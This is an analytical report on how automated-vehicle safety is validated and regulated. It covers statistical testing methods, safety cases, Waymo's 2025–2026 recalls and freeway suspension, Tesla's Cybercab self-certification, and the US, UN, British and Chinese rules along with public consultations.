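*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a method for reusing evidence from a car's past driving when its surroundings change but the car does not. In the paper's example, a car has driven through a winter without failure and must now be shown to be safe in summer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult situations make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving. The assessor is also 80 percent confident that the car fails in fewer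 than one in 10,000 driving situations in either season. The method uses the least favourable set of prior beliefs that fits these statements.

After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be 84 percent confident that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to 90 percent, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer situations would. Further winter driving adds less and less.

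The result depends heavily on the 90 percent figure, which is a judgement that the weather statistics support but don't determine. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also leave software changes, which worried Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, to future work.

Developers can test some software changes by replaying old sensor recordings through the new version. This works reasonably well for a detector if the cameras and their positions stay the same, but it works badly for planning. For example, if the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the driver behind would have reacted differently, but the recording shows only the original reaction.

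### Testing with fewer miles

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* compares ten ways to reduce test driving. One is to count an event that is more common than harm. Suppose the developer of an emergency braking system accepts one rear-end collision from needless braking every 10 million miles, and one in 100 needless brakings causes such a collision. The system may then brake needlessly once every 100,000 miles. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the developer has to test it for about 300,000 miles without any needless braking. A test that counted collisions would take about 30 million miles. The reduction depends on the one-in-100 rate, which may differ for a system that brakes harder or drives in denser traffic.

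Another approach is to measure how close each encounter came to a collision and extrapolate from the closest ones. Some studies have obtained plausible collision rates this way from far less driving, but their results depend on how closeness is measured. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that near misses predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases, which matter most here.

Developers can also accept a lower confidence level. The car industry sometimes uses 50 percent for components. That level would cut RAND's requirement from 275 million miles to 64 million, but a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass half the time.

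The review finds that none of the ten methods can fully replace driving on real roads. Several are mathematically sound, but they need figures that developers can get only from road driving or from earlier systems that may have behaved differently.

### Scenarios and simulators

Most developers now rely on scenario tests, in which they put the car in chosen situations, such as a child running out from behind a bus, instead of waiting for them to happen. These tests find many faults quickly, but it is harder to say what a good result means.

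Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the quantity that matters as the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario:

θ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if the car fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) describes how often x occurs in real driving. Suppose a car fails in 10 of 1,000 test scenarios. If those 10 represent one in a million real situations, θ is one in a million. If they represent one in 1,000, θ is a thousand times higher. The score of 99 percent is the same in both cases.

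Finding more faults does not always make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM programs in which over 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A search for odd scenarios may find many faults like these, while ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

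There is also no agreed point at which to stop testing. Testers often divide each variable into steps, for example pedestrian speeds of 1, 2 and 3 m/s, and test every combination. They assume that nothing unusual happens between the steps, but researchers have shown that this is not generally true.

Most scenario tests take place in simulators, so the simulators need testing too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this is as hard as testing the car. Suppose a simulator predicts one car's accident rate perfectly. The developer then changes the driving software, and once in 100 million hours the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator was right about the old version, but it may have no model of how people react to the new behaviour, because the old version never did it.

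This is a strong argument against using simulated miles to show that a car meets a target of one death in a billion hours. It is a much weaker argument against using simulators to find faults, because engineers can check a simulated crash on a test track or in the code more easily than they can check a simulated journey without a crash. Tests on a track use real tyres and sensors, but the surroundings are far simpler than a city street, and it is difficult to make several vehicles repeat a complicated scene exactly.

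### Safety cases

Before launch, someone has to decide whether this evidence is enough. A safety case is a structured argument for that decision. It breaks a claim such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk on these roads" into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The UL 4600 standard centres on safety cases, and some laws now require them.

Supporters argue that test results are hard to judge without an argument about what they show. In the van example, the safety case might claim that the car injures at most one pedestrian in a million hours. That claim would rest on three others: that people step out once in 100,000 passes, that the car misses at most one in 200 of them, and that it can stop or slow down enough to avoid injuring the rest. The 598 detected pedestrians support only the claim about misses. If all the tests took place by day, a reviewer can see that this claim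 is in doubt at night and that the injury claim depends on it.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers separate the argument that the risk is low from the argument that the evidence is trustworthy, and that they show how they deal with uncertainty. The uncertainty in individual claims adds up. If a case depends on four claims and the developer has 95 percent confidence in each, the confidence that all four hold may be as low as 80 percent. With 20 such claims, it may be as low as zero.

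The main objection to safety cases is that the company that wants to sell the car also writes the case. It chooses the claims and the evidence, and it has usually decided that the car is safe before it starts writing. Readers can check the stated claims much more easily than they can notice a hazard the company left out. UL 4600 offers limited protection against this because, as Loba and colleagues note, it contains criteria for judging a safety case but no process for constructing the argument.

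Outsiders often have even less information. Loba and colleagues find that companies' published safety reports frequently only imply an argument. The self-driving lorry company Aurora has published the structure of its safety case, but not the evidence for its claims.

A complete safety case is feasible for at least one component. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) cites the SMIRK project, which produced one for the machine-learning component of a system that brakes for pedestrians. A safety case for a whole car would have to cover many such components and how they work together.

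The usual remedy for the conflict of interest is independent assessment. Loba and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers look for specific reasons a claim might be false, and they want the case to include enough background for certification bodies and vehicle authorities to audit it. This should catch weak reasoning and missing evidence. It works less well if the developer chooses and pays the assessor, or if the assessor sees only the results the developer selected. An assessor who can demand the raw data, or require tests with 598 more pedestrians at night, is much better able to find out whether the detector works.

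## Checking and changing the limits once systems are in use

An assessor has to judge a safety case on limited evidence before launch, but the cars collect much more once they are in service. In the example with the parked vans, the developer assumed that a pedestrian steps out once in 100,000 passes. A fleet that drives 10 million hours a year passes nearly 4 million vans a week, so if the assumption is right, it should meet about 38 such pedestrians in that time. If one week's logs contain 380, the developer learns that the assumed rate was ten times too low.

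The developer can respond by lowering the speed limit past parked vans. A repair, such as making the brakes respond faster, could let the car keep a higher speed, but it needs testing first. If the logs contain far fewer pedestrians than expected, the developer can widen the envelope instead.

The logs omit what the car fails to detect. If the car doesn't detect a pedestrian, the logs won't show one unless the car hits them or someone checks the video. If the car passes a road closure sign without recognising the sign, the logs will show an ordinary trip.

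### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case. When the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been harmed. In the van example, one indicator is the number of pedestrians who step out per 100,000 passes. Others measure how often the car brakes hard, passes close to a cyclist or breaks a traffic law.

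Near misses and violations reveal a problem much sooner than deaths do because they are far more common. The robotaxi fleet in the earlier example drives 200 million miles a year and causes 1.6 deaths. Suppose it also breaks a particular traffic law about 19 times a week, and a faulty update doubles both rates. The fleet would then commit about 38 violations in the following week, which would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 weeks at the old rate. Deaths would rise to 3.2 a year, but about one year in five would have three or more deaths even at the old rate, so a year with three deaths would not reveal the fault.

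Near misses are useful only if they predict harm, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that they do in rare, difficult cases. The usefulness of violations depends less on whether they predict harm. If a safety case claims that the car stops for school buses, each bus it passes illegally is direct evidence against that claim.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the US, a manufacturer recalls a vehicle by formally reporting a safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA. Waymo owns all the cars it has recalled, so its recalls usually involve a software update. The recall can come after the update, as in May 2025, when Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles that might hit roadway barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software older than a November 2024 release.

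According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's recall of December 2025 began when the company's monitoring found a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September and then driven on while the bus still had its stop arm out. In October, engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified them as blocking it.

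Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to correct this outside the normal release schedule, and all 3,067 vehicles had the new software by 17 November. There were no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 police citations. Engineers used the indicator to find the fault before anyone was hurt. But eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update, and Waymo's chronology lists no restriction on driving near school buses during that time.

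The repair also seems to have been incomplete. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether it had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a count of violations, since a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation.

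### Flooded roads

A restriction can take effect much faster than a repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo narrowed the operating domain of all 3,791 affected cars the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

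Waymo called this an interim remedy and was still working on a permanent one when it filed the recall in May. The restriction depends on predicting where water will collect, and it gave only limited protection. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets. Floods also stopped its cars in San Francisco in November.

### The freeway recalls of 2026

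Waymo opened its freeway service in 2025. By the end of November 2026, it had stopped the service twice because its cars kept entering lanes closed for construction.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars enter freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews these events and restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
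| 19 May | Waymo imposes new freeway restrictions |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software, and cars begin to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents occur in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall for closed freeway lanes |

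Press accounts differ on when Waymo restricted driving in the spring. ABC7 News mentions a restriction only after all 13 incidents, while The American Bazaar (2026) describes one in Phoenix after the April events. Waymo's amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), confirms that Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events and that seven more cars entered construction zones in May. The filing does not give the area or the end date of the April restriction. By 18 May, either the restriction had ended or some Bay Area freeways were still open to Waymo's cars, which fits The American Bazaar's account that it applied to Phoenix.

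The incidents also differed in kind. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs that closed the ramps to planned construction zones, while in the Bay Area they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo's response in April included better information about planned closures, but this would not necessarily have corrected the wrong priority. In the school-bus fault, the software also put a lesser duty ahead of a more important one.

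Two internal bodies made the decisions. The Field Safety Committee reviewed the incidents and imposed the restrictions. In May it did so within a day. The Safety Board decided whether to issue a recall. It first discussed this on 1 June, asked for more information about how the cars behaved near construction zones, and decided a week later.

The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and made more remote help available. It began returning cars to freeways four days before the last car received the update.

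*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that after eight more incidents in the autumn, Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into another construction zone. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses automated vehicles, then called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", and Waymo stopped the service in every market.

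Waymo's November recall over closed freeway lanes covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo had not finished the remedy when it announced the recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that freeway service was still suspended on 30 November. On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another for cars that did not respond properly to police officers directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had already completed that update.

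The DMV will lift its ban when Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. If the cars pass 3,000 lane closures without an error, Waymo can be 95 percent confident that they fail at fewer than one in 1,000 (the rule of 3/p). Waymo could collect this evidence with people behind the wheel. But if the whole fleet later passed 3,000 closures a day, an error rate just under that limit would still mean almost three errors a day. The DMV should therefore base the amount of evidence it requires on how much freeway driving it intends to allow.

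### Widening the operating domain

Adding places to an operating domain usually takes longer than removing them. The DMV approved a larger domain for Waymo that included San Diego, Sacramento and a new vehicle on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Waymo also needed the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve an updated passenger safety plan. Waymo applied in January 2026 and added a supplement in May. The CPUC approved the plan on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's decision (CPUC, 2026).

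In new places, Waymo starts with trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This caution makes sense because a limit that is too wide can kill people, while one that is too tight prevents some trips. Lifting a restriction after a repair deserves similar caution, since it also widens the domain and relies on software with little time on the road. Waymo's cars began to return to freeways in June, only nine days after the company started to install the new software.

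### Comparing crash rates

While these incidents accumulated, studies continued to find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The most useful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. IIHS researchers examined 1,692 federal crash records for highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They read the descriptions to select crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Without this step, the comparison would be unfair to Waymo, because automated fleets also report minor bumps that most drivers don't.

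Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68 percent lower than the 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas and years. Because there were only 64 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 76 percent, allowing for chance alone. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo also had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

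Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA notes that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes a person would report.

The study compares Waymo with the average human driver rather than the careful and competent driver of British law, but the difference is probably too small to reverse the result. If excluding impaired and distracted drivers cut the human crash rate by a third, Waymo's rate would still be less than half the reduced rate. The study provides much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would cause only about 0.5 deaths in 50 million miles.

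Waymo's own peer-reviewed study compares its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. It found 79 percent fewer crashes with injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). This is close to the IIHS figure, but the two studies cover largely the same driving. Their agreement is good evidence that Waymo did not choose a flattering method, though it adds little evidence about how the cars perform in other conditions.

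More recent figures come from Waymo itself. The journalist Andrew Hawkins, in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports the company's claim of 92 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, along with safety advocates' objections that the data are incomplete. By the autumn of 2026, Waymo was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes. The 170 million miles are well short of the 275 million without a death needed to show a lower death rate than that of human drivers.

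### Fewer crashes but broken limits

The low crash rates are consistent with the freeway incidents. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, so none of them would appear in a crash rate. The IIHS data also end in December 2024, before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public, so they cannot show whether its cars are safe on freeways, including in construction zones.

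Even a collision with a road worker would hardly change the total number of crashes. At the IIHS rate, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year would have about 28 crashes in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so one more would raise the number by less than 4 percent. But the additional risk would fall almost entirely on construction workers, who rely on cones to keep traffic away from them. Koopman proposed separate constraints for identifiable groups because of this kind of concentrated harm.

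Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, argues that people should judge these vehicles by consistent data over millions of miles rather than by one viral video. He is right that one video reveals very little about a fleet. But the November incidents repeatedly showed that Waymo had not corrected a known fault it claimed to have corrected, and a low average crash rate does not change that.

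The incidents show that the cars broke their limits, but we would need to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes and illegally pass school buses to tell whether the cars did so more often than people. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the school bus recall, but the filing does not include the figures.

### What outsiders can check

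Waymo holds most of the data needed to answer these questions. Its filings give the number of incidents but not how many closures the cars handled correctly. If there were 11 failures in 1,100 encounters with closures, the failure rate would be 1 percent, but with 110,000 encounters it would be 0.01 percent. A regulator deciding whether to reopen the freeways needs to know which rate is closer to the truth.

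Crash counts also need to be compared with mileage. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but that its crash rate per million miles is falling. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. Its researchers also warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) therefore calls for a better federal system for monitoring automated vehicles.

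Outsiders can detect some violations without the company's logs. The Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes of school buses, and Atlanta's schools recorded another six. A driver filmed the car that tried to pass the highway patrol. Such reports can show that a problem exists or that a repair has failed, but they cannot give a reliable rate of violations because they leave out those that no outsider observed.

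California has widened its reporting requirements and now lets local officials change the limits in an emergency. They can declare a temporary restricted area that automated vehicles must leave or stay out of, Sierra Daily News reports. An operator that ignores the order may have its permit restricted or suspended. The order goes directly to the company, so keeping cars out of the area doesn't depend on them recognising a cone or a police officer's signal.

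## Who decides what risk is acceptable

Most regulation lets public authorities decide whether and where an automated vehicle may drive, but leaves companies to set most of the numbers that determine how it drives. In California, for example, local officials can close an area to automated vehicles in an emergency, but they can't set how closely those vehicles normally pass a cyclist. The developer chooses that distance.

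| | Who writes the limits | Who gives permission before use | Who can change the limits later |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The developer | Nobody, unless the vehicle needs an exemption | The developer, or NHTSA through recalls and the terms of exemptions |
| California and Texas | The developer | The state's motor vehicle department | The developer, or the state by restricting or suspending its permission |
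| UN regulation, from 2027 | The manufacturer, in its safety case | A national approval authority | The manufacturer, under the authority's supervision |
| Britain, from 2027 | The developer, under ministers' principles | The transport secretary | The developer, or the government through conditions and sanctions |
| China's pilot scheme | The carmaker and the operator | Central ministries, with the host city's consent | The ministries, which can also suspend a pilot |

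### Self-certification in the United States

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. As Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains, they do so before sale, and the agency investigates afterwards if a vehicle appears not to comply. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, wipers and lights, but none yet tests how well software drives. A robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every federal standard and still drive badly, and NHTSA can act only once it finds a defect.

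NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports to find defects, and has required companies to submit them since 2021. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reports of alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's contacts with companies about reported crashes, including those involving driver assistance, contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. But the reporting order covers only crashes, so it doesn't require companies to report a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

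NHTSA has more control over vehicles that don't meet a standard. Their manufacturer can apply for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, for example by showing that they are at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. In the past, exemptions seldom came with conditions, and any conditions stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. Since June 2025, the agency has been willing to add an "operational authorization", with terms for the particular vehicles that it can change quickly. These terms act as a safety envelope that the agency can widen or narrow. For example, it could allow only slow driving in a small area at first and permit more later.

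NHTSA can decide in advance where and how a robotaxi may drive if the vehicle has no pedals and its manufacturer applies for an exemption. The agency has no such power over a car with pedals that runs the same software, although the software is probably a greater source of risk than the missing pedals.

### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla did not apply for an exemption for the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It self-certified the car and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved. One question is how much Tesla's certification relies on treating some standards as inapplicable to a car without a driver.

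The brake standard is the hardest to get around because it requires a foot control. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026), a Czech news report, describes the 21 questions that NHTSA sent Tesla on 10 September. The agency wants to know, for example, whether Tesla fitted a steering wheel and pedals for the certification tests and then removed them. US law forbids a manufacturer to certify a vehicle if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading.

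Tesla answered NHTSA by the 30 October deadline and asked it to keep the whole answer confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of the answer contains no information. Tesla did release a 30-page guide for emergency crews, which describes the Cybercab's operating conditions, including highways, city streets and rural roads, and moderate rain, fog or snow. Austin's residents can find out where Tesla intends the cars to drive, but not how it concluded that they meet the standards. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the answer stays confidential. By early November, the agency had not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard.

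The penalty for failing to answer or answering falsely is $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million. A single violation would have to last almost 14 years to reach that maximum.

Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* quotes Michael Brooks, head of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, who sees no reasonable interpretation of the standards under which the Cybercab complies. Tesla's engineering chief has said that the 2,500-vehicle limit would not apply to it. The dispute may end up in court, but the rule behind it may change first. In June, NHTSA proposed separate brake requirements for vehicles without manual controls. The current standards stay in force until the agency finishes that work.

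Tesla's rival Zoox, which Amazon owns, instead obtained a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards in July 2026. In return, it accepted the limit on vehicle numbers and had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles fully comply. Developers therefore have a reason to deny a breach, since conceding one brings more supervision.

State law fills part of the gap. California approves operating domains in advance. Texas has required commercial operators to obtain state authorisation since 28 May 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026). Operators need insurance, and their vehicles must have a recording device and be able to reach a minimal risk condition. The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Operators must also declare that they comply with federal rules.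 The evidence that the Cybercab complies is Tesla's own certificate, so both Texas and the federal government were relying on Tesla for this when the service began.

Whatever the outcome, the investigation will settle very little about how the Cybercab drives. Adding a brake pedal would bring the car closer to compliance but would not help it detect pedestrians.

### Plans for federal driving tests

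NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it had started work on performance requirements for automated driving. That summer, Stillman interviewed the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, about the plan in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. NHTSA wants to identify "behavioral competencies", the things an automated vehicle must be able to do, and to measure each with a test. It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

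The agency planned to start with a request for public comment in October 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a review of the agency's work dated 19 November, covers proposals on lighting and tyres and a December workshop on automated driving. It does not mention the request, so the work may be running late. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) points out that the transport department's strategy for automated vehicles, published in September, creates no binding obligations.

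By law, a federal standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms. Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. This favours tests with a clear result, such as whether the car stops for a school bus with its stop arm out. Such a test would have been useful in August 2025, when a new Waymo release made some cars drive past school buses. But a test of this kind would not cover a situation that NHTSA had not thought of. Under the present system, the government would write the minimum requirements and the manufacturer would still certify that its vehicles met them, without the government approving each vehicle.

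### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation. The United States, China, Japan and Europe all voted in favour. Britain's Department for Transport expects the regulation to come into force in early 2027.

There are two sets of rules because there are two treaties. Countries that apply UN regulations approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The United States and China belong only to the treaty on global technical regulations, whose rules don't bind a country until it writes them into its own law. Their votes therefore show support for the approach but don't yet change what Tesla or a Chinese carmaker has to do at home.

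NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked Americans in January for comments on the draft regulation. The draft requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. The manufacturer must also test the vehicle, submit a safety case and monitor the vehicle after launch. The UN regulation's general standard is that the vehicle must be at least as safe as one driven by a competent and careful human.

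The manufacturer still chooses the operating domain and most of the numerical limits, and the authority judges whether the argument for them is good enough. The trade association techUK defends this approach, arguing that no single measure suits every automated vehicle in every operating domain. A shuttle at 20 km/h and a lorry on a motorway do need different limits, but the authority then has to judge a case that the manufacturer wrote about itself.

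A safety case would also be hard to use as a US federal standard, because manufacturers are supposed to know in advance whether they meet such a standard, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. NHTSA could turn parts of the UN rules into tests, but those tests would probably cover less than a full safety case does.

### Ministers' principles in Britain

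Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The secretary must first publish a statement of safety principles, and Parliament must approve it. The Department for Transport expects the whole framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

The draft of June 2026 contains ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

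1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather, and keep safe margins
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
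8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits for which they were designed
10. suit the territory where they operate.

The ninth principle makes the safety envelope a public requirement. A vehicle must recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it might exceed them. The developer must respect the envelope but also decides what the vehicle is designed for, so the principle does not settle how large the envelope should be. The transport secretary can control its size through the authorisation, which can limit where the vehicle drives and what it does.

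The sixth principle is meant to stop a fleet from shifting risk onto one group, such as cyclists. But the word "disproportionate" allows some increase in a group's risk, and the draft does not define the word.

Once vehicles are in use, the government can investigate incidents, demand data and impose sanctions. The transport secretary must report every year on how well the fleet follows the principles. The company that obtained a vehicle's authorisation is responsible for that vehicle.

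### Permits in China

China also requires permission first. In November 2023, four ministries launched a pilot in which a carmaker and the company that will use the cars apply together, with the consent of the host city. The cars may drive only in the approved area. The industry ministry granted the first permits in December 2025, for two models that still need a driver ready to take over. One may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain motorways in Beijing.

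In this scheme, the speed limit and the list of roads are part of the government's permit. This is the clearest public control over an envelope among the five arrangements in the table, but the carmaker still chooses following distances and similar settings.

### What the British public said

The British government commissioned six workshops with 84 participants to find out what people thought of the "careful and competent" standard, as described in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Researchers held one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of three places: Leicester, a large city; Stirling, a small city; and the villages around Acle in Norfolk. Participants questioned an expert, discussed casualty figures and judged how vehicles had behaved in various incidents.

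The share of those surveyed who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38 percent before the workshops to 73 percent afterwards. The share who thought the standard could apply to both people and machines rose from 55 to 89 percent.

The 73 percent approval is weaker support for the government's standard than it looks. Many participants found the phrase "careful and competent" vague and accepted it only after the organisers presented it as clearly above the average driver. One non-driver in Stirling thought that half of all drivers already met it, while others in that group wanted it to mean the best 5 percent. When participants judged incidents, they rarely excused the driver and usually said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. That is a much stricter standard than British courts apply to people. The 73 percent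 may therefore have approved a standard close to perfection, which the draft principles do not require.

Drivers and non-drivers also saw current risks differently. Most participants in the driver groups believed that most British drivers are careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. People who walk and cycle may therefore want more from automated vehicles than drivers do, and a standard based on the views of the whole population might not reflect this.

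The participants largely agreed that the government should set the standard, and nobody suggested that companies should do it. Many objected, without prompting, to manufacturers "marking their own homework". When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world results. Participants also expected somebody to keep checking after launch, because they feared that companies would let standards slip once they had won customers.

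The study involved 84 people, and the researchers did not aim for a representative sample. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *CAV public acceptability dialogue* describes an earlier public dialogue that brought together over 150 people in five places in 2018. Such exercises are useful for learning why people hold a view and how information changes it, but much less useful for measuring how many people hold it.

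### Eighty responses from organisations and individuals

The government also asked for written evidence between June and September 2025. It received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, including 11 safety and road user groups, 9 insurers, 7 vehicle developers or manufacturers and 7 trade bodies. No disability group responded, although several respondents worried that automated vehicles might fail to recognise wheelchair users.

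Respondents disagreed about whether "careful and competent" was too low a standard. Critics argued that it would accept the current number of deaths, that machines have better senses than people and never get distracted, and that the public would tolerate machines only if they were far safer. Supporters considered it realistic and already higher than the standard of the average driver. Some thought a stricter standard would raise costs, delay deployment and drive investment elsewhere. One respondent worried that very cautious cars would annoy other drivers.

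The Department for Transport does not report how many respondents took each side. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. Neither set of responses can show what the country thinks, because people and organisations chose whether to respond.

The responses appear to have influenced some parts of the draft more than others. Of the 59 respondents who answered a question about adding a principle on equality and fairness, 85 percent wanted one, and the draft's sixth principle covers part of what they asked for. The government kept "careful and competent" as the level of safety, partly because nobody had defined a higher standard. But nobody has defined "careful and competent" as a measurable standard either. The government instead described the behaviour it expects, and could do the same for a higher standard.

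### Arguments for developers and regulators

The best argument for letting developers decide is that they know their systems and can act quickly. Waymo imposed its May 2026 freeway restrictions within a day, whereas NHTSA expects to spend years on its first driving tests. A regulator that had to approve every change would also delay fixes.

This shows that developers should be able to tighten a limit without asking anyone, but it is a much weaker reason to let them choose how much risk others must accept. A company that knows how injuries increase with speed still doesn't know how many injuries are worth a faster trip. The company also earns money from faster trips, while the injuries happen mostly to other people.

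Developers can lose a great deal from a serious crash. Cruise lost its permission to carry passengers without a driver in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business. Such losses give developers a powerful incentive to avoid spectacular crashes that are clearly the car's fault, but a weaker one to prevent crashes that people blame on the victim, such as a collision with someone who steps out from behind a van.

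Regulators have a better claim to decide what risk is acceptable, because voters can remove the politicians who supervise them. Regulators' main weakness is a lack of data. NHTSA had to ask Tesla, after the service had started, how it had certified the Cybercab, and the crash reports NHTSA publishes don't include the distance each fleet has driven.

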